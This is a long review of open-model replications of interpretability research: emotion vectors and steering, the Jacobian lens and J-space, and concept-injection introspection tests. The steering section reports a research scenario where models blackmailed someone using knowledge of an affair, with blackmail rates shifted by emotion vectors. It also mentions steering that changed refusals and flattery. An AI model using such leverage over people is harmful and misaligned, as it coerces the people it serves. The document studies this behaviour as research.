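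Gemma 3 1B was the exception. Its tuned version correlated at only 0.53 to 0.63 with the other five models, and its base version did much worse. In the base model, activations for even unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, meaning they point in almost the same direction. Jeong recommends reporting this figure alongside any comparison and distrusting the comparison if the figure exceeds about 0.95. Rescaling the similarities doesn't help, because shifting or stretching either set of numbers leaves their correlation unchanged.

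The emotion geometries of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 correlated at 0.81, but when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen gave up the correct one in 80% of conversations and Llama in 20%. The geometry therefore doesn't explain why Qwen gives in more often.

The agreement among models looks even more striking because changing the procedure almost eliminated agreement *within one model*. Jeong varied the eight settings mentioned in the discussion of precision, including the layer, the token position, whether the model sampled its words at random, and whether Jeong subtracted a neutral baseline or the overall average. Jeong changed all eight together, so nobody knows which matter most. Some combinations may have produced mostly noise, in which case the low agreement would be weak evidence about emotions.

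Layer choice alone could account for much of the difference between results. In Jeong's earlier study, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), the emotion vectors in SmolLM2 were nearly alike a quarter of the way through the model, where their average similarity was 0.96, and at the end, where it was 0.93. Halfway through, it was only 0.36.

Hollowell's baseline is also a reason for caution about the high agreement between models. All twelve models processed the same passages, so the words in those passages could produce part of the shared geometry.

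### Steering tests in open models

Hollowell, van der Ben and colleagues did no steering, so their results don't show that emotion vectors affect what a model does. The original paper's most striking claims depend on steering. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude while it chose between pairs of activities, and vectors that correlated with its preferences also changed them. In another experiment, the model had information about an affair that it could use as leverage. The Decoder reports that strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common and strengthening "calm" made it less common. Moderate amounts of "angry" also increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage. A replicator who tested only one strength could therefore miss the effect.

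Hong's *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeats the preference experiment on the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, also with 205,200 stories. The model chose between every pair of 64 activities, and Hong converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The results resembled Claude's without steering but were very different with it. Without steering, activities that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ratings, with a correlation of −0.71 compared with −0.74 in Claude.

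| Steering result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a vector's link to preference and its steering effect | 0.85 | −0.96 |
| Average change from a positive emotion | +212 ("blissful") | −4.6 ("content") |
| Average change from "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Range of the ratings | about 2,500 | about 690 |

The steering result is better described as a failed replication. The claim was that positive emotions make activities more attractive, but only 3 of 35 vectors moved the ratings in the predicted direction. Hong nonetheless counts the −0.96 as confirming a strong causal structure, because its magnitude exceeds Claude's. The effects are also tiny. Hong attributes this to Llama's narrower range of ratings, but the range is only 3.6 times narrower, while the effect of the positive emotion is about 46 times smaller.

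Llama's safety training can't fully explain the reversed sign. Hong suggests that this training makes the model reject unsafe activities more strongly under positive steering, but in an earlier trial on the same model, with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, the correlation was +0.87 and all ten steered emotions had the expected sign. Something in the procedure must therefore have contributed. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show whether changes of about five points mean anything.

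*Gemotions* includes the only blackmail test among these replications. It ran Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits to fit a 24 GB card, with 100 trials per condition. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% with added desperation, 82% with added calm, and 91% with calm subtracted. All three changes are in the predicted direction, but even the largest difference, 9 points between adding and subtracting calm, has a standard error of nearly 5, so chance could explain it. The high rate without steering also left little room for an increase.

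The evidence is better for behaviour more directly related to emotion. Xing and colleagues added emotion vectors while a model processed photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, this raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered that of the others by 1.43 on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steering changed the emotion the model named in 47% of images but the gender it named in only 2%. Vectors from stories worked about as well as vectors from images, even though the two had low cosine similarity.

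Sun and colleagues instead built their steering vectors from labelled emotional and neutral text in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, according to Choi and Weber's *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026). Van der Ben and colleagues report that steering along the resulting valence and arousal axes controlled how often these models refused requests or flattered users. This supports the idea that emotion directions influence behaviour, but it doesn't test Anthropic's vectors.

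A convincing test of the blackmail claim is feasible on one GPU. It would need several steering strengths, random vectors as controls, and a scenario in which a tuned model misbehaves about half the time without steering. Detecting a 10-point change with 80% power would take about 390 trials per condition, roughly four times as many as *Gemotions* ran. A test of assistant behaviour could start from the vectors Hollowell has released for all six Gemma 2 models, including the tuned 27B version.

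## Replicating the Jacobian lens results on open models

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) uses a model's gradients to compute a direction for every token in its vocabulary, so it doesn't require the list of emotions and thousands of stories needed to find emotion vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) introduced the method and used it to argue that Claude keeps a small set of concepts in a kind of working memory. Anthropic released the code and many of the test prompts, so outsiders could try the method on open models almost immediately.

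### How the lens works

Suppose we add a small amount to one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The final layer's vectors then change slightly at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, and the J-lens uses its average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \geq t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

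Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ is the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens and over all pairs of positions with $t' \geq t$. The Jacobian on a single prompt depends on how the model uses a concept in that prompt. Averaging over unrelated prompts keeps an activation's usual effect on the model's output at the current and later positions.

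To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's own final steps, which are a rescaling, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and the conversion to probabilities:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to output that token. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

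A small example is a model with three numbers in its residual stream and no rescaling. The unembedding uses the first number as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "ant", but the later layers swap those two numbers. For an activation of (0.5, 4, 2), the logit lens scores "spider" at 0.5 and "ant" at 4, so it wrongly ranks "ant" first. The J-lens applies the swap before the unembedding, which gives (4, 0.5, 2) and correctly ranks "spider" first.

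J-lens vectors also let a researcher swap two concepts in an activation without changing anything else. The researcher measures how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contains, then exchanges the two amounts. In the example, this turns (0.5, 4, 2) into (4, 0.5, 2), and the later layers then produce "ant".

### The J-space and the claims about Claude

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations one can build by adding positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most. They chose 25 because, in Claude's middle layers, adding more J-lens vectors typically improved the fit less than adding random directions did. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most about 10% of its variation.

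The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious when many specialised brain processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has similar functions, but take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, and their colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that several tokens can belong to one idea, so the J-space may hold closer to six separate ideas than 25.

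| Claim about the J-space | Main evidence in Claude |
|---|---|
| Claude reports from it | Swapping the item Claude was thinking of put the new one among its top five answers in 88% of trials |
| It holds intermediate steps | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs from 8 to 6; such swaps worked on 70% of two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 |
| Many tasks use the same entry | One swap of France for China changes the answers about capital, language and continent |
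| Routine processing bypasses it | Swapping Spanish for French changes the language Claude names, but it continues the passage in Spanish |
| It works in the middle layers | Readouts make sense from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth |

The third claim is less general than the example suggests, because only 76 of 192 such swaps gave the expected answer. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The first claim has a good control. Gurnee and colleagues built ordinary concept directions without the lens and split each into a J-space part, which held 6 or 7% of the variance, and a remainder. At equal strength, swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

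### Test by test on Qwen 3.6 27B

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, to review the work before publication. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also repeated much of it on Qwen 3.6 27B and reported the results in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts, skipping the first four tokens of each, whose activations are unusually large, and wrote new test questions.

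| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Multilingual: read and swap a concept behind a non-English answer | Replicated for both reading and swapping |
| Typo: find the intended word | Replicated |
| Association: find a concept that the text only suggests | Poor scores, but Nanda counts it as replicated |
| Verbal report: swap the item the model has in mind | Weak positive effect |
| Directed modulation: think of something while copying text | Moderate success |
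| Layer bands | Present but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Two-step fact recall | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step test needs the most care because it bears most directly on whether the J-space holds intermediate steps. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the intermediate step is France and the answer is Paris. If the vectors for France and Paris are similar, swapping France also partly changes Paris, which may change the answer without any two-step reasoning. In Claude, swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were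 too easy and relied on closely related pairs like France and Paris. If so, the claim remains untested in Qwen. Questions whose intermediate and answer have little in common, such as spider and 8, would make a better test.

Nanda suggests that the poetry and arithmetic replications may have failed because of experimenter error or because the model was less capable, which is the capability-floor problem. Changing Claude's planned rhyme from "fight" to "light" also changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning". Hanna and Ameisen found little of this backward planning in smaller Qwen3 models, which gives some independent support to the poetry result. The model's vocabulary may partly explain the arithmetic failure. Claude's lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 while it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, but a model that splits numbers into digits has no J-lens vector for 21.

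Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) have started to remove that restriction. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, they use the lens's top tokens as clues, have the model propose longer phrases, and compare each phrase's representation with the original activation. On 2,400 multi-step questions and five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, the right concept ranked in the top ten 36.6% of the time. A variant of the lens with a modified backward pass raised this to 54.5%.

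Nanda's decision to count association as a success is open to question. The test accepted only one answer per item, and Nanda judged from reading examples that relevant words still ranked far above others. That judgement may well be right, but Nanda made it after the scores came in. The Qwen results support the claims that the lens can find concepts absent from both the prompt and the next word, and that some of these concepts affect the output. They give much weaker support to the claim about chains of reasoning, and the review describes no test of whether routine processing bypasses the J-space.

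The same team tested whether the Chinese "what does it mean" tokens affect Qwen's output. Steering against them made Qwen miss the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and praise eggs as a breakfast food. The team chose the prompts by hand, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect, so the result is suggestive and needs further testing.

### What fitting a lens costs

One backward pass gives one row of $J_\ell$ for every layer at once, so each prompt needs one pass per residual stream dimension. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 4,096 passes. A backward pass over 128 tokens takes about 2 trillion operations, or roughly 5 milliseconds on an H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

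| Prompts | Backward passes | Estimated time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1 million | 5.8 hours |
| 25 | 102,400 | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 40,960 | 3.5 minutes |

For Gemma 2 27B, the same calculation gives about 22 hours with 1,000 prompts and half an hour with 25. Real code will be slower, but the ratio between the two times should hold. Using fewer prompts reduces quality only a little, since in Sonnet 4.5 a lens fitted on ten prompts already beat the logit lens.

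At the upper end of model size, Nanda and colleagues fitted a lens for a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, whose weights alone take 794 GB at 16 bits. Fitting it on four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. The lens did reasonably well on their tests, though they did not check it thoroughly. A small group could rent that hardware for an hour, so the harder part is getting a backward pass to run on a model that large.

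Many replicators can use a published lens instead of fitting their own. According to *J-Space* (2026), an explainer with a worked example, Neuronpedia has published lenses for dozens of open models, along with the fitting recipes. The lens for Gemma 3 4B averages over 616 Wikipedia passages. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* adds lenses for eight models, each in the standard and the modified version. Reading with a finished lens needs only a forward pass and one matrix multiplication per layer.

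### A laptop, an AI agent and GPT-2

*JLence* is a replication on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory. It covers Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion, all at 32-bit precision. Computing the full matrices on a very small set of text took from 90 seconds for the smaller Qwen to about 20 minutes for the larger Gemma. In checks of the code, setting $J_\ell$ to the identity reproduces the logit lens exactly, and the changes predicted by the Jacobian match those from nudging the activations directly to within about 2%.

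*JLence* reports that five of six findings recurred, but several of the five rest on one or a few prompts. It also follows a blog post by Nikolenko, and its closest numerical matches are with that post's results rather than Claude's. The France-to-China swap changed the answers for capital, language, continent and currency together. As a control, *JLence* applied the same swap to a question about Germany's capital, where the answer should have stayed Berlin. It did in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but Gemma 2 9B answered Beijing with a probability of 0.72, so the edit evidently changed something broader than France in that model.

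The finding that did not replicate was selectivity, the claim that routine processing bypasses the J-space. Swapping Spanish for French changed the language the models named, as in Claude, but also made them continue the passage in French. *JLence* suggests that selectivity appears only in much larger models. The position of the edit may also matter, since Gurnee and colleagues swapped only at the question's tokens.

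A second test of selectivity, which removed J-space directions from Gemma 2 9B, is harder to interpret than *JLence* allows:

| Directions removed | Loss in multi-step reasoning | Loss in routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| J-space | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random, same number | 31.8% | 42.9% |

*JLence* counts this as a failure because the two losses in reasoning are nearly equal. But removing the J-space hurt reasoning twice as much as routine tasks, while removing random directions did the reverse, which at least hints at selectivity. The language swap is the clearer negative result, and the best evidence so far that a central claim about Claude may not hold in models small enough for most people to run.

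An AI agent did nearly all the work for the next replication, Elie, *J-space, open models*, running the experiments and drafting the article. The human author, who disclaims expertise in the field, contributed some ideas and discussed the design. One experiment measured how long a small change to an activation keeps affecting the output. If the middle layers retain information, a change there should affect the output for longer than a change in other layers.

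In 4,096-token passages, a nudge in one of Qwen's middle layers had 26% as much effect 96 tokens later as it had 12 tokens later, and the effect kept shrinking with distance. The agent had first used 128-token passages, where the figure was 56% and the curve was nearly flat between those two distances. But only the first 32 positions in a 128-token passage have a token 96 places after them, so the long-distance measurements came entirely from the start of each passage, where activations are often unusual.

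On the longer passages, nudges in the early layers still faded most slowly, followed by those in the middle layers and then the last layers, which doesn't favour the working-memory reading. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) also conclude from a mathematical analysis that the lens mostly captures effects on the near future.

The correction is more trustworthy than most of Elie's results because it has a clear cause and overturned the more exciting finding. Someone who knows the field still needs to check the exact percentages, and the data are public. The results also bear on an objection in *No Space Like J-Space*, thezvi's round-up of reactions, that a lens averaged over 128-token passages can't reflect circuits that work only in longer texts. When the agent combined its long-passage measurements for two models into ordinary lenses, they correlated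 at 0.996 and 0.987 with the standard ones. A short window therefore seems to have little effect on ordinary readouts, though it badly distorted the measurement of distance.

The failed replication on GPT-2 is weaker evidence against the J-lens than its one-sided scores suggest, partly because the models were small and partly because of how it tested the lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* mainly scored each lens by how well it recovered the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues had reported that the J-lens does this badly in Claude, worse than even the logit lens through most of the layers. They regard that as a merit because they want the lens to show the model's unspoken steps. The J-lens also lost on a second test, which used the five tokens after the next one and was closer to the lens's purpose. But in ordinary text those tokens are mostly common words, which seldom reveal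 a hidden intermediate step.

Two details from GPT-2 are useful for fitting a lens. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the correct token's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, whereas leaving out early tokens made no meaningful difference in Claude. When the author kept only the largest 1% of entries in $J_\ell$, the J-lens won the comparison at 7 of 11 layers, but its top choices over 60 prompts were only nine tokens, all commas, spaces and similar filler. The score alone would not have revealed this; the author found it by reading the output.

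### Whether the logit lens would do

Some critics think the Jacobian adds little. According to AXR Lab, the writer Erik Hoel argues that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure, and that open models show no clear division into early, middle and late layers.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is very useful in practice and captures much of the J-space, though less reliably in earlier layers. To support the J-lens, they compare the two on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. The J-lens revealed the step more often than the logit lens on all six, though only by a modest margin on two-step recall and association. Its directions also had more influence on the output. When Claude answered two-step questions, removing the J-lens directions disturbed its predictions about twice as much as removing the logit lens directions.

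Nanda attributes the J-lens's advantage to the fact that it also counts words the model may output later, while the logit lens targets the next word. After "Michael Jordan", for example, a model retrieves the concept of basketball, but "basketball" is unlikely to be the very next word. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the J-lens to the current position, most of its measured advantage disappeared. Nanda also considers the choice of lens much less important than the existence of a working memory. On that view, structure that appears under both lenses supports the main claim, since it is less likely to be an artefact of either method.

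The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens varies across open models. In the Gemma 3 4B example, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 under the J-lens and after layer 26 under the logit lens. *JLence* reports that in Gemma 2 9B, "Paris" became the top token six layers earlier under the J-lens than under the logit lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) covers models that run the same layers repeatedly. In one, the J-lens gave a probability of 0.54 to the sport the model was avoiding naming, while the logit lens returned fragments of punctuation. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens found the right word without the J-lens's correction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the logit lens fails entirely on two older model families, BLOOM and OPT. Since the logit lens needs no fitting, running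 it first shows whether a particular model needs the J-lens.

Hoel's second point is harder to settle because people judge the evidence mostly by looking at a chart. Elie's agent found three blocks of layers in Qwen3 1.7B, Nanda saw four or five in Qwen 3.6 27B, and Hoel saw no clear division. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that showing only some of the layers made the transitions look sharper. A replicator should therefore not expect the published boundaries to hold in another model.

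A more serious doubt concerns the directions themselves. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes a test that pushes activations along a candidate direction and checks whether the model responds as it does to its own features. J-lens directions in Qwen 3.6 27B failed. This made Ferreira da Silva less confident in the J-lens, but also in the test, because the lens works well in other respects. Nanda had expected the directions to be noisy approximations, and thinks the noise matters more for editing activations than for reading them. That would fit the Qwen results, where several swaps were weak. It is also a reason to run the same swap with an ordinary difference-of-means direction before concluding that a model lacks the mechanism.

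## Replicating reports of injected concepts

Researchers use emotion vectors and J-lens directions to find out what a model represents, and concept injection to test whether the model can report it. They add a concept direction to the model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that the best Claude models sometimes do. Several teams have since run versions of the test on open-weight models with 4 to 405 billion parameters. Many of these models respond to the injection, but the response depends heavily on the prompt, and researchers disagree about what it shows.

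### The experiment on Claude

In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. To make the vector for a word like "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before Claude's answer to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. On injection trials, Lindsey added this vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

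Another Claude model graded the answers. A correct report had to be coherent and claim to detect a thought before naming the right concept. The order matters because a steered model tends to mention the concept whether or not it has detected it. If its answer began with "bread", it could infer from its own words that a concept had been injected. In one failure, with "ocean" injected, Claude denied detecting anything and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

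Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The 100 trials without an injection produced no false alarms, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Claude usually missed weaker injections, and stronger ones made its answers incoherent. When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the injected concept.

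### Detecting a concept without naming it

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues used almost the same prompt on the tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, which fits on one 80 GB card. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, with 100 trials each. Gemma detected 38% of the injections and gave no false alarms. It named the right concept in 47 to 66% of its detections, depending on how easy the concept was to detect. By Lindsey's stricter standard, its success rate would therefore be around 18 to 25%, close to Claude's. Both studies used the layer and strength that worked best.

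The average hides large differences between concepts. Gemma detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. Garlic and thunderstorms were among the easiest, and pillows and irony were among those it never detected. Claude did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so a short list of words could make either model look much better than the other. The absence of false alarms also depends on the trial number given in the prompt. Macar and colleagues used only 1 to 10, and they found that "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples.

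Apples also appear in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, where Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two models far too large for one GPU. The ranges below cover the injection layers and include only coherent answers.

| Model | Detects an injection | Names the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4–54% | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32% | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |

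Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without reliably knowing what it is. They argue that wrong guesses would otherwise resemble the injected concept. But they told their grader to accept any related word as correct, so few near misses could count as wrong. The preference for "apple" is still striking, but the grading partly explains why the wrong guesses don't resemble the injected concept.

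Their other experiments are better evidence. When they steered Qwen only until the end of the prompt, it still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or late layers. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. It seems that the model first detects an anomaly, and continued steering then makes the right word more likely later in the answer. A replicator should therefore report detection and identification separately and, in at least some trials, stop steering before the answer begins.

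### A signal that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed the vector even earlier. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then switched the steering off and asked the model about it. Any trace of the injection had to come from the keys and values the model had cached for the earlier tokens. They began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes", averaged over nine concepts.

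The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Telling these rates apart by sampling would take about 39,000 answers per condition, so most researchers would have reported a null result. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then gave the model a document that explains how cached keys and values carry information forward and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and to 0.8% without one. The 39.9% isn't comparable with Claude's 20%, because this model didn't have to name the concept.

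The logit lens shows a signal inside the model even when it answers "no". The probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48 of 64, approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their much larger models on trials where the models denied detecting anything. On unrelated factual questions, injection mostly made "yes" less likely in the middle layers, so the signal isn't a general push towards "yes".

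Sampled answers can give a null result even when the model has an internal signal of the injection. Anyone with the weights can check for this signal with a single forward pass per prompt. If the signal never reaches the output, it shows only that the model carries information about the injection, which is a weaker claim than Lindsey's that models can report it.

The same document had very different effects in other models. Each score in the table is the average of how often the model answers "yes" after an injection and how often it answers "no" without one, so guessing scores 50%.

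| Model | No document | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

In Llama, the document raised the false alarm rate to 97%. The 37.9% accuracy implies that Llama said "yes" on about 73% of injection trials, so the injection made "yes" less likely. In Qwen2.5-72B, the explanation itself evidently wasn't needed, since documents on other subjects helped too. Accuracy ranged from 79 to 94% across the five documents, which included a cheerful text about gardening and a page of Latin filler.

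Other wordings had large effects in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Asking whether some concept "seems particularly salient" produced scores of 68 to 84%, the highest when the prompt also contained the Latin filler. But this question is easier, because the model can answer it without representing that anyone intervened. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as a change to the weights worked about as well as the accurate one, so the model probably can't tell what kind of intervention took place.

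*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the pattern seen in Claude but Qwen2.5-72B did not. The Qwen2.5-72B result agrees with the 55% without a document, but someone who ran only that paper's prompt would wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task. Gemma 3 27B is less sensitive to wording, but a rigid answer format suppressed its detections, though not those of Qwen3-235B.

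A fair comparison between families needs at least one prompt shared by all models and one tuned for each model. Researchers should tune prompts on one set of concepts and test them on another, because the best of 24 prompts will look better than it is on the concepts used to choose it. Every prompt also needs its own trials without an injection, since without them the 73% in the Llama test would have looked like a success.

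### Ruling out a bias towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest injection at the first layer raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when the question was unrelated, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. Without the unrelated questions, the model would have appeared to detect injections with up to 97% accuracy.

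Larger models pass this test. Injection didn't make Claude say yes to unrelated questions more often, and it moved the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B probabilities by less than 0.2 percentage points. In Qwen3-235B, the clearest exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", where "yes" rose to 23%, perhaps for the same reason that the model guesses "apple".

Easy factual questions are a weak control when researchers compare probabilities, because the model already assigns almost all the probability to one answer. If the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits starts at −10, adding 3 raises the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to only 0.09%. If "yes" starts at 5%, adding 3 raises it to about 51%. Comparing logits avoids this problem, as does using harder questions.

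Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included four confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids (they don't). Injection shifted the answers to these by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injection when the prompt included the explanatory document. With some other prompts, the answers to the confusing questions shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore come from a general loss of confidence, but four questions are too few to estimate how much.

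Random vectors of equal length test whether any large disturbance would produce a report. They had almost no effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Claude detected no random vectors until they were about four times as long as the usual concept vectors, and then it detected 9 out of 100. These results rule out size alone as the explanation, but not a general anomaly detector, because random directions may have less influence on later layers.

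Asking about a different model is a more demanding control. Lederman and Mahowald steered Qwen while it read a transcript about another model, then asked whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. Qwen had no evidence of this, but for injections in certain layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. For injections in the early layers, it said "yes" much less often about the other model, and in an earlier version of the paper they took this gap as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its own states.

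However, the prompt about the other model was also much longer. When Lederman and Mahowald wrote an equally long version about Qwen itself, detection in the early layers was just as low. A short prompt about another model produced far more "yes" answers, but often still fewer than the original question did. They have since lost confidence in the claim of direct access. Anyone who uses this control should match the length and layout of the two prompts.

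They also kept the form of the prompt but asked about absurd things. At one of the best settings, the steered Qwen said in 29% of trials that it could feel its hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the detection rate at that setting, so some of the effect is specific to the question about injected thoughts. But a replicator who asks only about breathing underwater would miss this bias toward saying yes.

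Singh and colleagues raise a different problem. In the usual experiment, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone changed its activations, so a correct report doesn't show which of the two the model detected. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. Lindsey's definition of introspection requires the model to represent its own state internally before reporting it, and Lindsey acknowledges that the Claude experiments don't show this directly. So far, the evidence that open models detect something unusual is stronger than the evidence that they monitor their own activations.

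### Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters

Simply asking small models whether they notice an injected thought mostly doesn't work. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested four small models before and after fine-tuning them to detect injections, using test concepts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training |
|---|---|---|
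| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% |

None of the trained models gave false alarms on clean inputs. But the second column shows that models can learn the task, which differs from Lindsey's finding that Claude does it without such training. Rivera and Africa also found that the trained Gemma recognised only vectors similar to those it had trained on, and its score on a set of maths problems fell from 83% to 13%.

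Small models do much better when asked where the injection happened, a question that also avoids the bias towards "yes". In Llama 3.1 8B, where the plain question had failed, Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also identify which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first third of the layers. Earlier injections may have much the same effect as a strange word in the text.

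In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) improved the task by adding "none" as an answer and including trials without an injection. They read the answer from the logits at the first output position, so they didn't need a language model as a grader. The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the ten positions.

| Model | Finds the injected position | Says "none" without an injection |
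|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Injecting random vectors of equal size gave below-chance accuracy. Putting the concept's name into the text instead of injecting it also gave low accuracy, so the models aren't just detecting an odd word. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, which makes the scores higher than they would be for ordinary concepts. The choice of labels also had a large effect on accuracy. Without an injection, Llama correctly answered "none" in 97% of trials when the labels were letters in order, but in only 13% when they were digits in random order.

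These results suggest that when a model of this size fails to report an injected concept, it may still carry usable information about the injection but not be capable enough to answer an open question about its own thoughts. The localisation task needs little memory and no grader, so it's a good first experiment for someone with a 24 GB card.

### What post-training changes

A base model is a poor choice for this experiment, although Hollowell could use one to replicate Claude's emotion geometry. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a thought in 42% of trials without an injection and in about the same share of trials with one. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, which has a public checkpoint from each stage of training. The model still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate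 good answers, but it could after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

They then repeated that stage with 5,000 pairs. After DPO, the detection rate was 14 points above the false-alarm rate, but after training to imitate only the better answers, it was 14 points below. Randomly swapping the better and worse answers removed the benefit of DPO. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered, since even training on pairs about mathematics alone gave a gap of 8 points.

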